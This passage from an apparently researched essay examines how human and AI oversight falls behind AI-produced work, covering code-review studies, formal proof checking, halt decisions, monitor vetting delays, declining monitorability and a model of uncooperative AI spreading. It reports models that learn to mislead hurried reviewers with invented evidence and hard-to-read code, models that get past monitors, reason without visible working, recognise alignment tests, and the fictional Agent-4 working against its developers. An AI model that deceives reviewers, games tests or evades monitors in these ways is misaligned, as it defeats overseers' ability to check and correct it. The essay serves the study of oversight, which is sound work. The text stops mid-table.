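Leike also listed exceptions. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to check. A reviewer who can't safely run a suspicious program might find it easier to rewrite the program than to find a hidden fault in it.

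John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks these exceptions are closer to the norm. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he argues that most things in his house have faults he would have paid to avoid, because buyers don't know which features to examine and manufacturers therefore have little reason to improve them. He expects research delegated to AI to go wrong in the same way. He isn't reassured by the famous mathematical problems that seem hard to solve but are easy to check. Those problems belong to a class called NP, whose answers are easy to check by definition, and he thinks most practical problems fall outside it.

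One commenter replied to Wentworth that a good reviewer sends back anything too hard to follow. This deals with work that confuses the reviewer, but not work the reviewer is wrongly confident about. The commenter thought such cases were rare, but participants in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment were no less confident where they missed more defects.

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, reported little progress in supervising hard tasks that lack clear criteria, though he noted that people could still read and understand what models produced.

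Reviewers can fall behind even if Leike is right about how hard checking is, because his example compares the time people take to review a paper with the time people take to produce it. A 12-hour review is short next to 1,000 hours of human work, but if a model writes the paper in an hour, the review takes twelve times as long as the writing.

### What kind of check the work allows

How far people fall behind depends on how much of the checking they have to do themselves.

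| Kind of work | Example | What does most of the checking | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checkable | A sudoku, a formal proof | A program | Make sure the program checks the right thing |
| Checkable against an outcome | A new drug, a faster algorithm | A trial or measurement | Design the test, pay for it and wait |
| Dependent on judgement | A research plan, a safety assessment | People's reasoning | Nearly everything |

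Checking the first kind can take very little time. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025) gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost none to check. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) similarly divides AI safety research into work that raises a measurable score, ordinary experimental science, and conceptual work. He is fairly optimistic about the experiments, because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. He is more worried about conceptual work, where people can do little to check an answer except think about it.

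*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that tasks that seem checkable also involve judgement calls. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it sees. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. But after a mistaken safety assessment, a developer might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

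### How quickly the unread work builds up

Suppose an agent finishes a task every 20 minutes and a person needs two hours to review each one. The number of reviewers needed is

tasks finished per hour × hours per review = 3 × 2 = 6.

In an eight-hour day, the agent finishes 24 tasks and a single reviewer reads four of them. Reading the other 20 would take the reviewer another 40 hours, or five working days. After 20 working days, 400 tasks are unread. If the agent also runs through the night, it finishes 72 tasks a day, and reading them all takes 18 reviewers working eight-hour shifts.

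Six reviewers per agent is a bare minimum, because it leaves no spare time to recover from a slow review or a busy morning. In a standard queueing model with one reviewer, where tasks arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average wait before a review starts is

*u* / (1 − *u*) × average review time,

where *u* is the share of the reviewer's time that reviewing takes up. With two-hour reviews, a task waits eight working hours if the reviewer is busy 80 per cent of the time, and 38 if the reviewer is busy 95 per cent of the time. Several people sharing a queue would have shorter waits, but their queue also grows without limit as their spare time runs out.

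The number of faults that get through can be calculated in a similar way. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, models changes to code that rest on out-of-date information, but the arithmetic works for any fault. If an agent produces *r* tasks a day and people can review only *c* of them, the number of faults that get through each day is

*q*(*r* − *cd*),

where *q* is the share of tasks with a fault and *d* is the share of faults that a reviewer catches. If 5 per cent of tasks are faulty and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of the faults in what they read, 1.04 faults get through each day. If the agent doubles its output, 2.24 get through. The reviewer catches 0.16 a day in both cases, so every extra fault escapes. Gholinejad's numbers are illustrative too, and he uses the model to argue for a tool of his own.

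### What the remedies cost

The table compares five ways to use one reviewer's 40-hour week. At full speed, the agent finishes 120 tasks in that week, and six are faulty. The reviewer catches 80 per cent of the faults in tasks they read properly. The other percentages are assumptions chosen to show how the five ways differ.

| Remedy | Tasks finished | Faults caught | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
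| Read 20 tasks chosen at random | 120 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| Skim all 120 for 20 minutes each, catching 30% of faults | 120 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Read the 20 that a model ranks as riskiest, which contain 70% of the faults | 120 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Make each task checkable in 30 minutes, and read 80 | 120 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Slow the agent to 20 tasks, and read them all | 20 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Random sampling catches the fewest faults for the output it allows, but it is the best way to measure how common faults are. Skimming catches more faults here if a hurried reader spots more than about 13 per cent of them. However, a hurried reader will mostly spot the obvious ones, and a company may believe that someone has reviewed everything.

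Letting a model clear the routine tasks saves the most time for the least effort. But nobody reads what the model wrongly clears, and each false alarm uses up one of the 20 places. The model may also be a poor judge of work by models from its own family. An AI code-review company sponsored a survey of 377 engineers and managers, in which 47 per cent said that their organisations relied on AI agents to review code those same agents had written (Kerner 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*).

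Slowing the agent is the only remedy in the table that lets almost no faults through, but it gives up five-sixths of the work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues for limiting what enters review whenever volume persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. A company then has to choose what to let in. If an AI model chooses, it may make the same kinds of mistakes the review was meant to catch, and if people choose, they use up the time the limit was supposed to save. A fixed quota for each team or agent avoids both problems, though it may hold back good work.

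Making work easier to check shifts some of the effort to whoever produced it. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, asked developers which changes to their organisation or workflow had helped most. The most popular answer, which 27 per cent put among their top two, was expecting authors to review their own code, by hand or with AI, before submitting it. Telling reviewers what the author intended followed closely, at 26 per cent. These figures reflect developers' opinions, not measured effects. Training a model to write solutions that are easier to check, as in prover-verifier games, can have a similar benefit but may make the model less accurate.

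### Software: more code, thinner review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completed. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

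| Share of code changes | Before the increase | After the increase |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares imply that the number of changes with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Comments are an imperfect sign of careful reading, since a good change may not need one. Still, the pattern suggests that each person could closely review only a fairly fixed number of changes and quickly approved the rest.

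The company saw no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, and they had no data on incidents or on how hard the code would be to maintain. They also found that AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer than others to get from the first human review to completion, after allowing for size and author.

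Larger datasets also show slower review. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a study by two Harvard economists, Fiona Chen and James Stratton, of records from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents* (Cross, 2026) reports, apparently from the same paper, that review time rose 49 per cent at firms using AI coding agents, while the volume of code rose by up to 30 per cent. Reviewers also asked for corrections nearly twice as often, up from 13 per cent. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) notes that at Meta, changes per developer rose 51 per cent in a year and the lines of code in each rose 106 per cent, which together would roughly triple the code each developer submits. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours there was falling.

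The time a change takes to be accepted can be misleading on its own. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes were accepted faster than people's, although the overall difference was negligible. One explanation is that some were never reviewed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-written changes received no review. It also cites a study of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. He and colleagues found no such increase at their company.

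The evidence on defects is less consistent. Google's DORA research programme found in 2025 that organisations using more AI delivered software faster but less stably (Baolin and Harvey, *Balancing AI tensions*). Baolin and Harvey suggest that developers often spend the time they save writing code on checking it. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026*, based on 22,000 developers, reported that bugs per developer had risen 54 per cent and incidents per change had more than tripled.

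Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, later published much less alarming figures. *The AI code quality mirage* reports that incidents per change rose by 14.5 per cent, although monthly incidents rose by 125 per cent. If both figures describe the same firms and period, the number of changes nearly doubled, so most of the extra incidents came from making more changes rather than worse ones. Users are affected by the total number of incidents, so a company can harm them more even if its average change is hardly any riskier.

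Giving reviewers AI tools has not been enough to remove the bottleneck. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026, and 82 per cent had used AI to review code. Most of those asked thought it had made their reviews better and faster. Yet those who used it found it no easier to keep up with the volume, and if anything slightly harder. Heavy workloads may have led them to adopt AI, so this doesn't show that the tools failed.

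### Mathematics: a short statement in place of a long proof

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A computer had checked the proof, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November (Dan Kagan-Kans, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, 2026). The committee also objected that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026), a fault that a proof checker can't detect.

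People had less to interpret in another proof from the same autumn. In early November, an AI system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing, on the third day of a run. The proof was certified by Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof written in its formal language. Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had also gone through the proof and understood it. Lean had already established that the steps were valid, so the experts didn't need to read the proof to find that out.

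People must still check that the formal statement means what its authors claim. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture comes down to a fairly short statement about polynomials. For Yang–Mills, stating that the theory exists requires a list of technical conditions, and only a specialist can tell whether the formal version includes the right ones. Reading the statement also reveals what a proof leaves out. OpenAI's result, for example, settles half of a prize problem, but the other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November.

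A badly written statement can make a certificate worthless. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so if someone uses them to state a theorem about temperatures below zero, the theorem covers no cases, and Lean will accept a proof of any claim about such temperatures. The reader also has to confirm that the proof doesn't assume a difficult step. This is quick because Lean can list the assumptions a proof relies on.

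The human effort therefore depends mainly on the length and difficulty of the statement and its definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. The capability gap also matters little, because an invalid step is no more likely to pass Lean's check when a more capable model writes it, even though Lean is far less capable at mathematics than the models whose proofs it checks.

Formal checking is harder to apply elsewhere. Wentworth gives the example of a contractor who delivers a large piece of code. To check it formally, the customer would first have to state exactly what the code should do, and Wentworth thinks this can take at least as much work as writing the code. Formal checking helps most when the goal is much simpler than the solution.

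### Science: more ideas than experiments

In most sciences, no program can certify a result, and researchers have to wait for experiments to run. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (2026), who said that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

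The survey recorded how scientists thought their backlogs had changed. A longer list of ideas also isn't necessarily a problem if it lets a laboratory choose better ones to test. But someone has to make that choice, and nobody can check it until the experiments are done.

*Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that authors who don't check their AI-assisted work pass the job to reviewers for journals and funders, who can't realistically reconstruct every analysis. Some reviewers now use AI too, and the paper warns that agreement between models is not independent evidence.

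Leike's NeurIPS figures show how much the reviewing load could grow. If a paper takes 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review, a field that reviews its own papers spends about 1.2 per cent of its total writing and reviewing time on reviewing. If AI cuts the writing to 100 hours and scientists use the time saved to write more papers, that share rises to nearly 11 per cent. If writing a paper took ten hours, they would spend more time reviewing than writing.

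### What hurried reviewing does to people and models

When reviewers are short of time, a model can more easily win their approval without doing the work properly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. The researchers asked people to judge answers about long stories and solutions to programming problems, produced by the same models before and after this training. People had roughly three to ten minutes for each.

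Nobody had asked the models to mislead people, but the training made them better at convincing people and no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the stories and 18 for the programs. On the stories, the trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming problems, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' simple tests.

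Training a model on hurried approvals therefore teaches it to produce what a hurried reviewer will accept. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that the same pressure will affect research by AI agents, and that the remaining errors will be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to notice them. It also predicts some mistakes that no human researcher would make, such as giving a test file a name that tells the model it is being tested. A company can reduce the effect of hurried approvals on training by keeping them out of its training data, or at least by recording how long each review took.

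Heavy reviewing also wears people down. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56 per cent of developers said code review drained them more than it had before AI-assisted coding, and 24 per cent disagreed. About half said they had less patience and focus for it. While 47 per cent said they now more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, 19 per cent said they did so less often. The developers answered from memory, and the survey did not test whether tired reviewers missed more faults.

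Nearly half of the developers who had used AI for review worried at least half the time that relying on it made their own review inadequate. Developers suggested ways to make AI comments more accurate or easier to read, but Newman and colleagues found no strategy for dealing with over-reliance.

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to judge well. Developers have traditionally learned from reviewing one another's code, but 62 per cent said reviewing now felt less like an opportunity for mentoring, and half said it had become less useful for learning new ways to write code. Developers were divided on whether it still helped them understand their company's software.

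A more direct measurement comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI aid. The doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before the centres introduced the aid, and in 22 per cent of those they did without it afterwards. Other changes over the period might explain some of the drop, and finding a growth is very different from reviewing code. But if reviewers of AI work lose skill in the same way, they will be less able to catch the faults that the AI misses.

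Making checks easier may help more than telling people to be careful. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which people engaged more with an AI's output when checking it took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. It notes that nearly all of this evidence predates agents that could work alone for long periods.

### Acting before the review is finished

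A company that can't review everything in time can still limit the harm by letting work take effect and reversing it if a later review finds a fault, as Anthropic did with many of its agents' actions. This works for a code change that staff can undo, but not for a sent email or the deletion of the only copy of a file. When an action can't be undone, the company has to stop the agent on suspicion and investigate afterwards.

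OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It said that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

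The 35-second halt time doesn't include the time to notice the problem and decide to act. An agent that takes an action every five seconds would take seven more after the order to halt. If half an hour passed before a person saw the alarm, which was the limit for serious cases in OpenAI's monitoring of coding agents in March, the agent would take 360 actions before anyone could give the order. Halving the halt time would prevent three or four actions, while halving the delay before the order would prevent 180. Stopping the output also doesn't undo anything the agent has already done.

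The person in charge doesn't need to be sure that something is wrong. Halting is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the problem is real, *H* is the harm that halting now would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the interruption. If a two-hour halt costs $5,000 and could prevent $1 million of harm, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of a real problem is above 0.5 per cent. At that level, 199 of every 200 halts would be false alarms. Pausing all of a company's most advanced training for 11 days costs far more, so a company that can stop a single job can afford to act on weaker evidence.

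Somebody must also have the authority to stop the process. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a company can include a person in the process who sees too little, gets involved too late or lacks that authority.

OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. For these decisions it has introduced safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. A company faces far fewer of these decisions than code changes by its agents, so its reviewers can spend weeks on each one.

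## Why the gap may widen, and what could narrow it

While a developer spends weeks or months deciding whether to trust a model as a supervisor, newer models keep arriving. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every *T* months, and the supervisor is *D* months older than the model it supervises. The newer model then leads by a factor of

2^(*D*/*T*).

The table compares a vetting delay of six months, a figure chosen only for illustration, with one of two months.

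| Capability doubles every | Lead with a six-month delay | Lead with a two-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.0 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 months | 8.0 times | 2.0 times |

Even when progress is fast, each new model leads its supervisor by the same factor as the last one did, as long as the doubling time and the delay stay the same. The gap on this measure widens if the doubling time shortens, if vetting takes longer, or if a developer leaves an old supervisor in place.

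### How old the supervisors are

Real delays have been shorter than six months. Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and was using it to monitor Mythos Preview by April. But Opus 4.6 was still reading the largest share of the company's agent output in mid-July, five months after the assessment. OpenAI had almost no delay in March because its main monitor was its most powerful model. This avoided the capability gap, but the model had a very short record. The monitor ran at its maximum reasoning effort, according to miclchen in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*.

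A supervisor's age therefore depends on both the vetting delay and how often the developer replaces it. If a developer vets each monitor for two months and replaces it every four, the monitor in use is between two and six months old.

A developer needs a measure of capability to turn these ages into a lead. METR uses the length of the tasks that an AI agent can reliably complete, measured in the hours a human expert would need. It first estimated that this length doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the length has doubled about every three and a half months for recent models, or grown roughly tenfold a year. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) gives a doubling time of three to four months. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has found that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models can complete also doubles every few months,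 and that the doubling has become faster.

A model now leads a five-month-old monitor by a factor of 2.7, compared with 1.6 at the old rate. The monitor doesn't necessarily miss 2.7 times as many faults, because METR measures the work that models can do, and noticing that an agent deleted the wrong folder takes much less skill than a day of programming. The lead matters most for faults that a supervisor can recognise only if it could have done the work itself.

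### Has progress sped up?

Recent evidence that the gap may widen comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

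On this scale, a supervisor six months older than the model it watches would once have trailed it by 0.011 and would now trail it by 0.078. To return to a gap of 0.011, OpenAI would have to use a supervisor less than four weeks older than the model.

However, loss does not measure how well a model can supervise. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss leaves out what models learn through reinforcement learning, such as how to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly as agents or as monitors. There is also no known rule for converting a fall of 0.1 in loss into a change in recall.

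Two broader indices of capability have stayed on trend while the loss figures have not, according to a METR note described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. To explain the difference, METR suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output, but it calls this a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research.

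The break may also be a one-time jump. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a commenter argues that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If that is right, the gap will be wide only until a model from after the jump passes vetting. If loss instead keeps falling at the new rate, supervisors will keep trailing by more than they did before February 2026, unless vetting gets faster.

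METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence about one company. It drew on 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews, and found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

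If progress doubles in speed and vetting takes as long as before, the lead is squared, so a lead of 2 becomes 4. Across METR's range of estimates, the new lead would be between 2.1 and 7.5, so uncertainty about the pace of progress leads to much larger uncertainty about the gap.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration in one of its four measures of AI progress, which was based on a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. A monitor that reads a record once, without tools, also works under tight limits, so it might gain less from recent training than the agents it watches, though nobody seems to have tested this.

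In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. METR's later assessment is evidence against that view, at least for Anthropic. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the pace is also becoming harder to establish. This matters for supervision because a developer has to measure its newest model to know how far the supervisor has fallen behind.

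### Jumps between models, and models that stay internal

The doubling formula assumes smooth growth, but one release can be a much larger step than the last. Anthropic treated Mythos Preview as such a step. When it assessed the model's risks in April 2026, it gave less weight to its experience with Opus 4.6 than it would have if the two models had been closer in ability.

Anthropic's argument for Opus 4.6 rested partly on the model's resemblance to Opus 4.5. A jump in capability weakens that kind of argument, so the developer has to collect more new evidence before the new model can take over as supervisor. The jump also leaves the old supervisor further behind, so the gap can widen while vetting takes longer.

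Comparing a monitor with the newest public model can understate the gap, because developers may already have newer models internally. Anthropic was using Model 2 internally without planning to release it, and OpenAI's loss figures included an internal model that Cotra and Denain left out of their trend line.

Keeping a model internal gives its developer time to vet it before public release, but if staff use it before then to write code and run experiments, it needs a supervisor from the first day. It is also building future systems, so a missed fault could do lasting damage.

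### Why oversight may get harder even if the supervisor improves

A supervisor can also become less effective because it has less information about the model it supervises. In May 2026, UK AISI published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), based on interviews with 25 experts, a review of research and the institute's own analysis. It identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. These affect four things a supervisor can examine: a model's internal activity, chain of thought, actions, and messages to other AI systems.

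UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* acknowledges that existing methods largely work well on today's models, but warns that they depend on features developers never guaranteed. These models mostly reason in readable text, store their memories as text, and have limited ability to recognise a test and change their behaviour. If a model reasoned entirely in its internal activity, monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

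The experts disagreed about whether such models would take over, whether monitoring actions would be enough to prevent harm, and whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave reveal much about its behaviour in real use. Jordan Taylor, the report's lead author, wrote in a post about it that he personally thinks oversight is "pretty decent" at the moment, but that current models may be unusually easy to oversee. The report is a careful collection of expert judgements, but interviews can't establish how likely each problem is.

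By December, the institute had tested models before their release and found that many of the features that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

One of the tests asked models to solve maths problems without writing out their working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had solved problems that would take the same student about six minutes. In simulated tests, recent models also got past monitors more often than earlier ones.

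The maths result matters because older supervisors depend heavily on written reasoning. Maths problems are only a rough guide to what a model could plan without writing out its reasoning, since planning a long piece of sabotage is a different kind of work. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful where bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

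Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, a change OpenAI says was unintentional. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' thoughts to become harder to monitor. OpenAI researchers had already warned in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Dou, Wei and colleagues) that changes in training, data or scale could make reasoning less useful to a monitor. In their practical tests, monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only actions, so losing it would weaken monitoring.

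### How falling behind could become permanent

A developer needs reliable supervisors to build better ones, because AI models grade the tests that a new monitor has to pass, write much of the code around it and label the examples it learns from. If those models miss certain faults, the new monitor may have the same blind spots. That monitor then helps vet the next model, and the developer may miss the problem because the tools that should reveal it have failed.

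Apollo Research describes a worse version, in which misaligned models used for AI research pass their misalignment on to their successors. But as long as the current supervisors are reliable, each one can help the developer build a better replacement.

EleutherAI, a research group, has turned this argument into a mathematical model. It divides the AI work that goes into building future AI into two pools. Cooperative work helps people oversee and correct the next generation, while uncooperative work makes the next generation harder to oversee. Each pool tends to reproduce itself. The main variables are:

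| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *u* | Uncooperative share of AI work, 5% at the start |
| *c* | Cooperative share, equal to 1 − *u* |
| *h* | Human work, relative to AI work |
| *k* and *j* | Shares of cooperative AI work and of human work that accidentally produce uncooperative AI, called leakage |
| *r* | How well uncooperative AI reproduces itself compared with cooperative AI, 1 if equally well |
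| *O* | Share of uncooperative behaviour that developers have detected and fixed |

The amount of new uncooperative work is

(1 − *O*)(*kc* + *jh* + *ru*).

Everything in the second bracket would become uncooperative if nobody intervened, and detection and repair remove a share *O* of it. Human work stays constant while AI work grows, so *h* shrinks towards zero. If *h* is negligible, *r* is 1 and repairs waste no work, then for a fixed *O* the uncooperative share settles at

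*u* = (1 − *O*)*k* / (*O* + (1 − *O*)*k*).

With leakage at 10 per cent, *u* settles at about 9 per cent if developers detect and fix half of the uncooperative behaviour, and at 23 per cent if they fix only a quarter.

In the full model, *O* changes too. People and cooperative AI improve detection, while uncooperative AI works on evading it. New kinds of failure also appear as AI does more of the work. A rise in *u* therefore tends to lower *O*, which raises *u* further.

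Under EleutherAI's central estimates, *u* levels off at about 25 per cent. It passes 10 per cent, which the group treats as the start of high risk, about 1.4 years after AI contributes as much as people do to building AI. This timing assumes AI's contribution doubles 2.4 times a year. Nothing changes suddenly when AI's contribution overtakes people's, so a developer waiting for an obvious moment of handover might never see one.

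The result depends heavily on the estimates. Halving the leakage would bring *u* to just under 10 per cent. So would making detection and repair three to six times more effective, or making uncooperative AI about 30 per cent worse at reproducing itself. With somewhat more pessimistic values, uncooperative AI would take over completely.

EleutherAI admits that it has only weak evidence for several of these values. Its model also keeps leakage constant, assumes that repairs never hit cooperative work by mistake, and treats all misbehaviour as if it reproduced itself, which isn't true today. The model helps identify which quantities to measure, but it can't show that real supervision is heading for 25 per cent or any other figure.

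In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, a fictional company uses copies of a model called Agent-3 to monitor its more capable successor, Agent-4. The copies find suspicious signs but no proof that Agent-4 is working against its developers, and the company has to decide whether to slow down. In EleutherAI's calculations, too, some warning signs would probably remain visible, and a large slowdown would be needed if leakage were as high as the scenario implies. But Agent-4 becomes misaligned in a distinct event, whereas EleutherAI models the change as gradual.

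The scenario shows how a supervisor's warning might be too weak to act on, but it isn't evidence that one will be, because Agent-3's findings are invented. A real company could break the cycle with checks that don't depend on its latest supervisor, such as questions with known answers, proof checkers, or people reading randomly chosen records. The loss becomes permanent only if those checks disappear or can no longer cover the work that matters.

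### What could narrow the gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. This is broader than the capability gap, and automation can widen or narrow it. Automated researchers produce more work to check, and companies may employ fewer people who understand it. But automation can also free people from routine work, and agents leave far more detailed records than human researchers do. Developers can watch agents continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with human staff. More capable agents may also make fewer mistakes.

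Supervisors improve along with the models they watch. In most of the oversight games that Engels and his co-authors studied, more capable models were clearly better guards, so regularly replacing an old supervisor with a more capable one should help.

Checking is also becoming cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If monitoring costs fell at that rate, a company that can afford to read 0.2 per cent of its traffic could read 2.6 per cent a year later for the same money. But if its traffic also grew tenfold, it could read only 0.26 per cent.

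Companies could instead spend the saving on better judgement. Opus 4.8 cost 42 cents a record in Apollo Research's comparison. If the estimate applied to monitoring, then a year later a monitor of the same ability would cost about three cents a record, slightly less than the best low-budget judge in that comparison. Companies could then check all their traffic with a monitor as good as the one they now reserve for a small part of it. But they would still be checking new agents with a monitor only as capable as the previous year's, and running more copies of one monitor adds little because the copies share most of their errors.

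On some tasks, such as checking formal proofs, the supervisor doesn't need to be as capable as the newer model. Developers can make more work checkable in this way by asking for proofs, measurable results or actions that a simple program can verify, but they can't do this where the quality of the work depends on judgement.

Developers can also narrow the gap by vetting supervisors faster. To keep the newer model's lead below a factor of 1.5, the supervisor can be no older than about 0.58 times the doubling time for capability. That is about four months if capability doubles every seven months, and two months if it doubles every three and a half. Anthropic's two months of vetting for Opus 4.6 would barely meet the stricter limit at first, and the monitor would exceed it as it aged.

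Some of the vetting is easy to speed up. Automated tests can run in parallel, and a thousand copies of a model accumulate as many hours of use in one day as one copy would in almost three years. Those hours are weaker evidence than three years of varied use, because the copies may all face similar situations. They are even weaker evidence about a model that waits to misbehave until it considers it safe.

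Tests may also become less informative. METR's *Notes* include a study by Girit, Hariharan and Shor in which AI investigators examined 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake. A model that recognises an alignment test could pass it without being trustworthy, so a developer that runs more of these tests to vet models faster may save time but have less reason to trust the models.

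The remaining option is to slow the development of newer models. OpenAI did this briefly in autumn 2026, when it paused its most advanced training. In November, Pachocki proposed a more systematic approach, in which each company would set limits based on loss and other measurements and would not cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Mowshowitz (2026) thought loss was a good candidate for one of the measures in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's loss figures, though he thinks a complete system would have to compensate for the weaknesses of loss as a limit.

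This kind of rule would directly address the vetting delay, because supervision would set the pace. Its success would depend on the milestones, because a company could meet an easy one without being able to supervise its next model. A limit based only on loss would still allow large gains from reinforcement learning. Companies would also have an incentive to keep going if their competitors did.

### Signs that the current supervisor is no longer enough

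A steady rate of alerts is not a reason to keep a supervisor. Suppose 4 per cent of an old model's records are bad and the supervisor catches 80 per cent of them, so it correctly flags 3.2 per cent of all records. If 8 per cent of a new model's records are bad and the supervisor catches only 40 per cent of them, it still correctly flags 3.2 per cent, but the bad records it misses have risen from 0.8 to 4.8 per cent of the total. EleutherAI found the same difficulty in its simulations, where every safe path had a dangerous one that looked almost identical from the outside.

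The developer therefore needs signs that don't depend on the supervisor's own count. Any of the following should stop it from relying on that supervisor for the work affected:

| Sign | How to look for it |
|---|---|
| Recall on the new model's faults is below the level set in advance | Plant faults as subtle as the new model can produce, and repeat this for every new model |
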